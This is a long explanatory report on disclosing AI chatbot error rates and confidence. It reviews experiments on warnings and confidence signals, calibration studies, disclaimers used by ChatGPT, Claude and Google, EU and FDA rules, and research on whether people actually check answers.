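The confidence shown with an answer had a small effect on how accurate people rated it. On a scale from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62, which is still well above the middle of the scale. The type of confidence signal made no significant difference to these ratings.

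People were no better at noticing the errors themselves. In the groups with confidence signals, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. A signal that reliably separated right answers from wrong ones would therefore have added information people couldn't get on their own, but they might not have given it enough weight.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right, and this mattered far more than any signal. In the groups with confidence signals, trust rose by about half a point on a five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.4 points after a wrong one. It fell most when the wrong answer had come with a confident signal. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious signals may therefore be better, although in the logic puzzle study, too much caution led people to reject good advice.

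The experiment may underestimate the effect of a signal in practice. Participants were rating someone else's conversation, had no decision to make and saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare a confident answer with a doubtful one. Their ratings also don't show whether they would check the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants, who could check, changed their behavior after seeing a phrase that carried no information.

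A signal would be clearer with an explanation of what it measures, such as "Of 100 answers that this assistant marks this way, about 85 are right." For long answers, marking the doubtful parts may work better, as one of the interviewees proposed. But Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance and also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

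### How well can current models report their own confidence?

The confidence ratings that current language models give their own answers are still unreliable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

The test used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 70% of the time but always gives 100% confidence scores 0.30. One that always gives 50% scores 0.25, whatever its accuracy. An overconfident model can therefore score worse than one whose confidence is uninformative.

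Language models are still usually overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Models that reason at length before answering gave more nuanced estimates. The problem is much worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked to give their confidence as a percentage, answer close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

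A company might get a better confidence signal from a model's internal calculations than from the confidence the model states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites evidence that models represent how likely they are to be right separately from the confidence they express.

A company can also correct a model's confidence figures before users see them. If only 80% of the answers given 95% confidence are right in tests, the product can display "80%" instead. Cao and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method on their skin classifier. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 11 points to 6 on 50 test images. They chose the best of five correction methods using those same images, so the improvement on new images may be smaller.

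Correcting a model's confidence scores makes them match how often it is right, but can't make them distinguish right answers from wrong ones if they didn't already. If a model claims 95% confidence in nearly every answer, correcting the scores would leave it like the system Yona and colleagues describe, with accurate figures that don't help people find the errors.

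## What do general warnings achieve, and what must products disclose?

Few chatbots reliably mark their doubtful answers, so most users see only a short notice near the box where they type. This notice can't identify the doubtful answers, but it might make people more careful in general. Several experiments have tested such warnings, with mixed results. The law could instead require companies to publish a measured error rate, but such requirements rarely extend to ordinary chatbot users.

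### Do any of the notices give a number?

In 2025, ChatGPT's notice read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", according to Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. Toolnavs' *Claude's three most common prompts* gives similar wording for Claude: "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." In November 2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues) described a similar line at the bottom of the screen as the usual format for ChatGPT and Gemini. None of these notices includes an error rate.

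ChatGPT's notice has become shorter over the years, but no more informative. In 2023 it read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" (Willison, 2023). Willison called this warning clearly inadequate shortly after a lawyer submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented.

OpenAI seems likely to keep such a notice for a long time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company would advise users to double-check until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, which reports the remark, also puts the error rate of GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, at about 10%. Under Turley's policy, the notice would stay even if that rate fell to 1%, so users can't infer the error rate from the notice.

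Google has used several notices on AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In November 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* reported that Google was testing a larger notice, "Double-check important information", after using a small one, "Check important info", since at least April. But a *Guardian* investigation in February 2026 found that health summaries first appeared without a warning. Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that users had to click "Show more" and scroll to the end to find "AI responses may include mistakes" in smaller, lighter type. Google replied that the summaries themselves often advise people to seek medical attention.

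Some users may not realize that AI wrote the summary. *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the "AI Overview" label had disappeared from some results on desktop, though not on phones. Teenagers get more frequent reminders that AI responses can contain mistakes, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*.

The companies explain more on their help pages, but mostly in words rather than numbers. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* uses the word "occasionally", and OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists common kinds of error, such as invented quotations and wrong dates. A reader can't tell from these descriptions which product is wrong most often.

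OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* is more useful because it gives users some help in choosing what to check. It says errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are complex or very specific, and when the answer depends on recent information.

Google's help page also advises people to click the links to supporting pages, but those pages may not confirm an answer even when it is correct. The AI company Oumi found that AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 were right 91% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). For 56% of the right answers, though, the linked pages didn't support what the summary claimed.

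### Do warnings stop people from copying an AI's mistakes?

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings on a simple task. Participants played clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI advised them on 60 pictures and got 10 wrong, all with the same 60–40 mix of colors. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, to see whether they had picked up its mistake.

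In the first experiment, each of 175 Spanish-speaking students was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments recruited 198 and 243 people online, and some of them instead read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

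| Experiment | Message | Errors while the AI was advising | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second | None | About 30% | About 28% |
| | General warning | About 17% | About 14% |
| Third | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

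Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The averages fit that conclusion, but the difference between the groups that read these two messages was not statistically significant. The clearest result was that people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing, but this difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

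The general warning roughly halved the errors in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, it made almost no difference while the AI was advising. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people after the advice stopped, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI's help. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning worked.

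The first experiment also shows that knowing the error rate can help very little. The students who read nothing about accuracy copied the AI's mistakes most often, even though they estimated its error rate best. They said afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. All the mistakes were on one kind of picture, and noticing that would have helped them more.

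The "80% correct" group gave the worst estimate, an average error rate of 35%. Some of them may have mistakenly entered the percentage correct instead of the percentage wrong, which would be another reason to state both.

The warnings didn't make people worse at classifying the pictures that the AI got right. But the third experiment's unassisted group showed that the task was easy, so a warning only had to remind people to trust their own eyes. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar law can't rely on their own judgment in the same way.

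In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people harder questions. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The researchers made half the advice on the logic questions wrong.

One group of participants saw only the advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", and a third saw it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted in red and pink. A fourth group saw advice containing arguments for an answer but not the answer itself. The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answer differed from the AI's.

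| Version | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% |

Bo and colleagues divide the first percentage by the second. A ratio of 1 means that people accepted wrong advice as readily as right advice. Of the three versions, only the disclaimer improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount, from 1.17 to 1.62.

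This evidence for disclaimers is encouraging but fragile. The researchers made 12 comparisons between the ratio and that of the plain advice, counting three definitions of reliance on the jar questions, and only this one showed a significant improvement. If the comparisons were independent and nothing worked, there would be a 46% chance of at least one such result. The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve people's final answers.

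The researchers had asked participants not to consult anything else, so nobody could follow the disclaimer's advice to verify. Any benefit must have come from participants thinking harder, or from a general reminder that the AI could be wrong. The random expressions of doubt in Kim and colleagues' study may have worked partly in the same way. Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that is always there.

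Highlighting seems to have had a different drawback, making people more reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong. Like random expressions of doubt, this would do more harm when the assistant is usually right.

### Do more detailed warnings work better?

Zhou and colleagues compared the standard notice with a much fuller explanation of what can go wrong. Of their 500 US participants, 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, the reply assumed that a person planning a family had a husband.

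The four versions of the cards covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce such errors. None gave an error rate. All participants then viewed the same five health conversations, with replies from GPT-5.2, and answered questions about their attitudes.

Average trust was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the notice and 2.73 with the cards, a standardized difference of 0.45, which is close to what researchers usually call a medium effect. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, although all the examples involved health. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

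The cards didn't make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. People who saw the cards rated their confidence at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.97 among people who saw only the notice, and the difference could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming of the cards. But confidence was already high and may have had little basis, so a rise wouldn't have shown that people were deciding any better.

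In their comments, many participants wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Some also drew the wrong conclusions from the examples. One thought that a chatbot had retrieved a real person's medical records.

The cards did change some preferences for particular tasks. People who saw the cards were less inclined to choose chatbots over ordinary search for medical questions and for help living with a health condition than people who saw only the notice. They still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. This distinction seems reasonable, since a wrong fact matters less to someone who mainly wants company.

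Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cards corrected excessive trust. Among people who saw only the notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most, and the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. But the researchers measured this knowledge with only two questions, and they didn't compare anyone's trust with the chatbot's accuracy, so the lower level of trust isn't necessarily the right one.

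The comparison also favored the cards. People had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and write a reflection on the set, while the notice was easy to overlook. Chatbot users would probably click past the same cards. Because everyone in the comparison group saw the notice, the experiment can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the numerical methods of health communication don't suit chatbots, because people can ask anything and nobody can reliably say how often a prompt leads to harm. They instead recommend showing users where harm is likely to arise. But a company could publish an error rate for each topic and also explain which questions within it are riskiest.

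### Does admitting errors cost trust?

A company might worry that users will lose trust in a product if it discloses the error rate. The best-known evidence comes from research on official statistics and news. In 2020, the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as the number of unemployed people, presented as a single figure, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

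People noticed the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, and mainly when it was expressed in words. On this evidence, "possibly between 2 and 11 in 100" should reduce trust less than a vague statement that the true rate could be higher.

The comparison with AI is limited, because a range around an unemployment figure suggests that statisticians have been careful, whereas "5 answers in 100 contain a mistake" tells people that the product makes errors. Tests with AI have found a clearer loss of trust. Vicente and Matute describe studies that Kim and Song published in 2020 and 2023, in which people were told that an AI was 80% accurate, told that it had a 20% error rate, or told nothing about its performance. Both figures made people trust the AI less and accept fewer of its recommendations.

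In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, by contrast, participants relied on the system more when told its accuracy was high, and no differently when told it was middling. Kim and Song's participants may have expected accuracy above 80%. If so, publishing a low error rate could increase trust in an assistant.

Warnings also make a product seem less useful. Bo and colleagues found that people rated GPT-4o's advice as less helpful with any of the three changes, although only highlighting made it seem less accurate. A company could therefore lose users to its rivals if it adds warnings and they don't.

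A company that doesn't publish its error rate can also lose users' trust, but later. Warren and colleagues found that people lose trust when they learn that an answer was wrong. But users miss many of a chatbot's errors, so the company may rarely lose trust this way. It may have little commercial reason to publish its error rate unless the law requires it or its competitors publish theirs.

### Who has a legal right to accuracy figures?

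Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the level of accuracy to expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must describe how the system performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for.

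These duties apply to systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to many medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it about a medicine.

The provider must also give the information to the "deployer", which the Act defines as a person or organization that uses the system, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the provider must give the bank the system's accuracy figures. The bank must tell loan applicants that it is using the system, but it doesn't have to tell them how often the system is wrong. People who use an AI product for personal purposes aren't deployers, so this requirement doesn't cover them, though a medical app's instructions might still give its accuracy.

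The Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, the rules would not give ordinary chatbot users error rates. Their main safeguard under the Act is Article 50, which requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious.

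In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software intended for diagnosis or treatment. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that the labeling of AI medical devices explain what the AI does, how well it performed in testing and its limitations. For devices that patients or caregivers use themselves, it recommended material written for those users. This would likely apply to the skin-cancer app described earlier.

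This is the closest that either set of rules comes to giving ordinary people an error rate, but FDA guidance is only a recommendation. It also doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker doesn't intend it for diagnosis, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it.

Courts may also put pressure on companies by making them pay for false answers. Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google on May 28, 2026. Google's AI Overviews feature had falsely linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently because it had confused them with other companies.

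Google argued that users generally know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked pages. The court rejected this defense. According to The Decoder, it held that whoever makes a statement isn't normally excused just because others could disprove it through further research. It also observed that the summary made complete sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if people generally thought it unreliable.

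*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the ruling isn't final and that Google was preparing an appeal in June. The ruling protects people whom an AI makes false claims about, but doesn't give users a right to know the AI's error rate. It also leaves open whether a prominent warning in the summary would have changed the outcome. If other courts agree that a company can't rely on users to check for errors, companies will have more reason to reduce errors, though not necessarily to publish how many remain.

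### Could AI products carry something like a drug facts box?

Lawmakers who want a standard label for AI could model it on the *drug facts box*, which has been tested in medicine. Designed by the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, it is a one-page table that gives numbers for the benefits and side effects seen in trials, both for people who took a drug and for people who took a placebo or another drug. The similarly named "Drug Facts" panel on over-the-counter medicines in the United States lists uses and warnings but not how often the medicine works.

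Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomized trials of the drug facts box in 2009. Participants in both saw advertisements for two drugs, along with either a box for each drug or the pages of small print that normally accompany such advertisements.

The first trial, with 231 US adults, compared two heartburn drugs, one of them much more effective than the other.

| Result | Small print | Drug facts box |
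|---|---|---|
| Knew that one drug was a lot more effective | 8% | 70% |
| Knew that the side effects were similar | 38% | 80% |
| Would choose the more effective drug | 31% | 68% |

The second trial, with 219 people, covered two drugs that help prevent heart attacks and strokes. Of those with the box, 72% could say how much one of the drugs, a statin, reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those with the small print. Of those with the small print, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of 10 or more.

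These differences are far larger than most of the effects of stating an AI's accuracy or choosing one number format over another. But the small print was a poor source of information, so almost any clear table might have informed people better. Today's AI notices are similarly poor because they contain no numbers, so a table of error rates would probably teach users a good deal.

The box also helped people choose between two products with known results, and an AI version should help most with the same kind of choice. For example, it could show that in de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, 11 of every 100 English answers about voting from GPT-5.5 were inaccurate or incomplete, compared with 39 from Muse Spark. A voter could use those figures to choose a chatbot, but not to identify which answers need checking.

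Drugs are compared with a placebo to show what happens without the drug. For a chatbot, the comparison column might show how often people get the same questions wrong with an ordinary search engine. Users could then see whether the chatbot is better than their alternative, which they can't learn from an error rate alone. But each topic would need a separate experiment, and people's search skills vary.

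Trustworthy figures would also be harder to find for AI than for drugs. The FDA reviews drug companies' trial results before a drug goes on sale, whereas AI companies mostly set their own tests, and a chatbot can change within weeks. A standard label would therefore need common test questions, outside checks and an expiry date. Otherwise, companies could pick the tests on which their products did best, and the familiar format might make those figures look more trustworthy than they were.

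Good trial results did not make the box standard for drugs. An FDA advisory committee recommended in 2009 that the agency adopt it, but the agency did not. The trials measured what people knew and which drug they said they would take, not what they later did. Even if an AI label did well in similar trials, we still wouldn't know whether its readers would check more answers.

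## Do people who know the error rate check more answers?

For an error rate to lead someone to check an answer, they have to understand the rate, believe it applies to their own question, decide to check, and then do it. One tenant may understand that 5 of every 100 answers about housing law are wrong but think his own question is too simple to be one of them. Another may intend to look up the deposit rule but never do it. Even if four in five people got through each of the four steps, only about two in five would end up checking.

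A format that nearly everyone understands could still have little effect on what people do. Many AI experiments can't rule this out because they stopped before measuring behavior. Zhou and colleagues' risk cards, for instance, changed people's trust and preferences, but nobody in that study had an answer of their own to check. Health researchers have been measuring what people do with risk information for much longer.

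### Does learning about a health risk change what people do?

Genetic tests offer useful evidence because the result is personal and often comes as a number. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials in which adults received a DNA-based estimate of their risk of a disease. People can lower their risk of the diseases studied, such as lung cancer and type 2 diabetes, by changing their behavior. The comparison groups received either no estimate or one based on something else, such as family history.

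| Behavior | Trials | People | Effect of the DNA-based estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds of quitting multiplied by 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | Up by 0.12 standard deviations | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | Down by 0.03 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.08 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, though the one on diet came close. If 10 of 100 smokers would quit without a DNA-based estimate, the smoking result is compatible with about 7 to 13 quitting after receiving one.

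Only four of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, and most relied on people's own reports of their behavior. Self-reporting is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit, because people who have just learned that they are at risk may exaggerate how well they now behave.

Checking a chatbot's answer is more like going for a medical test than quitting smoking, because it is a single act rather than months of effort. In one of the stronger trials, researchers gave people who hadn't followed advice to get screened for bowel cancer an estimate of their genetic risk. Medical records showed that the estimate made no difference to whether they then got screened. Earlier studies had found more screening among people who learned they carried a high-risk gene, but those studies didn't assign people to groups at random.

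French, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?*, looked beyond genetics and examined nine systematic reviews, which together covered 36 studies of smoking, diet, exercise and drinking. None concluded that personal risk information had a strong or consistent effect. This evidence isn't fully independent of the genetic review, since one of the nine was an earlier version of it.

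The two reviews that covered numerical risk estimates were among the least encouraging. Scans and other images looked more promising, and so did "lung age", which tells smokers the age at which a healthy person's lungs typically perform as theirs do. Smokers who were told their lung age were about twice as likely to quit as those who weren't. That may be because a 40-year-old knows immediately that having the lungs of a 60-year-old is bad, while a percentage is harder to judge.

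*Advancing the communication of genetic risk for cardiometabolic diseases* (Law, Sultan and colleagues, 2023), a later synthesis, describes the results of earlier reviews as mixed.

### What if people do come to believe the risk is higher?

In *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014) found that raising people's sense of risk does change their behavior. This need not contradict these reviews, because the experiments they included had all succeeded in making people see a risk as more likely, more serious or more upsetting. They then measured what those people intended and did.

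| What the experiments raised | Effect on intentions | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of risk | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Sense of risk, belief that the recommended action works, and belief that one can do it | 0.98 | 0.45 |

These effects are in standard deviations. As a rough guide, if 30% of people would check an answer anyway, an effect of 0.23 would raise that to about 38%, and an effect of 0.45 to about 47%. In both rows of the table, the effects on intentions (the third step) are larger than those on behavior (the fourth).

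Sheeran and colleagues measured what happens after the second step, belief, while Hollands and colleagues and French and colleagues counted everyone who received an estimate, whether or not they believed it. If a third of risk messages raised people's sense of risk and the rest did nothing, the average effect on behavior would be about 0.08, which the trials of genetic risk and physical activity were barely precise enough to rule out. So risk information may well change the behavior of the people it convinces and still have almost no effect on average.

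With AI too, telling people how accurate a system is seems to have a limited effect partly because it barely changes what they believe. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, reading that a model was 90% accurate instead of 60% raised people's estimates of how likely it was to be right by less than 3 points.

The average effect may also be small because some people learn that their risk is lower than they feared, which gives them less reason to act. Similarly, AI users who had expected more errors would have less reason to check answers. But this doesn't explain the genetic results very well, because Hollands and colleagues found no clear sign that people with a high-risk gene changed their behavior more than people without it.

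French and colleagues suggest instead that the health studies left out what people need besides a sense of risk. Only three of the 36 studies had the stated aim of making people more confident that they could change, and only one had the stated aim of convincing people that changing would help. For AI, meeting those needs would mean showing people where to look up an answer and that looking it up catches errors.

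The second part of Ancker and colleagues' review of research on number formats contains 282 findings on how large a probability seemed or how people felt about it, but only 67 on what they did or intended to do. Just three presentation choices had moderate or strong evidence of affecting intentions or behavior: writing a probability as "1 in" some number, adding anecdotes, and describing an outcome as a gain or a loss. All three can change what people do or intend to do without telling them anything more about the size of the risk. These findings compare one presentation with another, so they can't show whether people who get a number act differently from people who get none.

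### When do probabilities lead to better decisions?

Weather researchers have found clearer benefits. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports experiments in which people played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to salt the roads. In one version of the task, which LeClerc describes in detail, salting cost $1,000 of play money. Not salting was free, but the company paid a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing.

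Deciding whether to salt before a possible freeze is the same kind of choice as deciding whether to check an AI answer. Salting cost $1,000 and always worked, while a freeze without salt cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 16.7% ($1,000 ÷ $6,000). The 304 participants each made 120 of these decisions and saw the actual temperature after each one. Someone who salted every night would have finished with $24,000, and LeClerc paid participants one real dollar for every $1,000 they had above that amount.

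In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) asked people to decide whether to salt roads. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low, and some also saw how uncertain it was. Those who saw the uncertainty salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have, and they trusted the forecasts more. People who got a plain recommendation to salt or not did no better than those who saw only the temperature. The two accounts of the study disagree on whether combining the recommendation with the uncertainty estimate helped. The 2011 conference summary reports no gain over the uncertainty estimate alone, while the 2012 paper reports that the combination worked best.

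People still fell short of the best possible decisions, but this is a success at the fourth step, which the health reviews rarely found. The task was easier because salting took one click, people had money at stake, and they soon learned whether they had been right.

The forecasts also gave a separate probability for each night, so the experiments are better evidence about confidence signals, or error rates by topic, than about a single overall error rate.

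The weather studies also leave some doubt about low probabilities, which matter most for AI systems that are usually right. LeClerc describes an earlier study in which seeing the chance of freezing didn't help people on nights when the chance was low but salting was still the better choice. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) found that people who were better with numbers made better decisions when given numerical uncertainty estimates, but that the estimates didn't substantially harm any group.

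### How often do people say they check AI answers?

In May 2025, before running their experiment on confidence signals, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified chatbot responses some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did.

The 94.7% doesn't show how often people check, since it would include both someone who looks up one answer in 50 and someone who looks up 49. On average, people neither agreed nor disagreed that they skip fact-checking unless an answer seems obviously false. Checking only those answers would be a poor rule for a system whose wrong answers sound as good as its right ones.

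The most common checks were searching online, looking at the sources the AI provided and reading what other people had said about the topic. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. People are probably right not to depend on a chatbot's stated confidence, which is still unreliable.

People's reasons for checking partly fit the checking rule. About 39% said they double-check when the subject is important or the stakes are high, but more people gave other reasons, such as making sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before sharing them (52.2%). When Warren and colleagues asked when it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79% named health advice and 77% legal advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. So people seem to have a sense of which questions deserve more care, whether or not they act on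 it.

### How often do they actually check?

Recorded behavior looks rather different. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) examined how people use an AI's sources. They gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity and made half of them wrong, which participants didn't know. Four answers came with links to three sources. Participants could click on these, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

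Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a link, 74 clicked for some of the four answers and 45 clicked for all four. On average, people clicked for about 26% of the answers that had links. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 93 people would never have clicked, and only one or two would have clicked every time. Many people seem to have a fixed habit of checking or not checking. *The Decision to Verify* found a similar split, with large groups who consulted outside sources for every question or for none. Hardly anyone in Warren and colleagues' survey said they always or never checked, but they were describing months of use rather than a single sitting.

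People also didn't pick the right answers to check. They clicked for 27% of Theta's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, clicking caught about one in six of the errors that people would have accepted. That is a small share, given that the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant. Clicking took about an extra minute. If time is worth $20 an hour and $50 is at stake, such a check is worth making only when the error rate is above about 4%. The threshold is almost the same for a five-minute search that catches 80% of errors.

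Links had some effect even though most people ignored them, as the next table shows.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

People who saw neither links nor an explanation agreed with Theta more when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Only links without an explanation made people agree noticeably more with the right answers than with the wrong ones.

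When Theta gave no explanation, links also increased the time people spent on a question, by about 11 seconds if Theta's answer was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. Some people evidently noticed that a source contradicted Theta and took time to work out which to believe, which an experiment would not detect by counting only clicks.

Three of the 12 explanations below Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves and disproved the answer, so people could have caught those errors without clicking on anything. In one, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so differences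 between the questions may account for some of the gap.

Asking the chatbot again didn't seem to help much either. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence went up in 19 cases and down in eight.

People may check more answers when they have a tool for checking within easy reach. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect.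 Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some could choose to press and others had to press before continuing. The rest saw neither.

Nearly half of the people given the optional button pressed it. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who pressed a button; the warning icon alone didn't lower it. People who chose to press the button may already have been more suspicious, so the required button is the fairer test of how checking affects trust. Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether the button would have made people trust correct answers more.

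### Has anyone tested error rates and checking together?

A direct test would be to tell some users how often a chatbot is wrong, tell others nothing, and record which answers each group checks. None of the AI experiments described so far did this, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What people learned about errors | Could they check? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Overall accuracy | No | Whether people followed the advice |
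| He, Buijsman and Gadiraju | Overall accuracy, sometimes with an analogy | No | Whether people followed the advice |
| Vicente and Matute | Error rate, accuracy or a general warning | Only by looking at the picture | People's own classifications |
| Warren and colleagues | Confidence in one answer | No | Beliefs and trust |
| Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) | Expressions of doubt | Yes | Answers, and searches that people reported |
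| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Nothing | Yes, with links | Answers, clicks and time |
| Liao and Sundar, in McVerry's account | A warning icon, for some | Yes, with a button, for some | Button presses and trust |

None of the experiments both stated an accuracy figure and gave people a way to check answers. The closest to a direct test is the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, in which people reported more internet searches for answers that began with "I'm not sure". The study shows that a message about possible error can get people to check, but the message was about a single answer, not the system's overall error rate.

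A direct test would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 30% of people checked without the error rate and 38% checked with it. Researchers would also need to choose stakes at which learning the rate gave people a reason to start checking. They should record which answers people checked as well as how many, since Kim and colleagues' participants would have gained little by clicking more often at random.

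### Why might people miss errors that are rare?

People who know the error rate and check answers can still miss errors, and research on visual search suggests they may miss a larger share when errors are rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of airport luggage screening.

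| Pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

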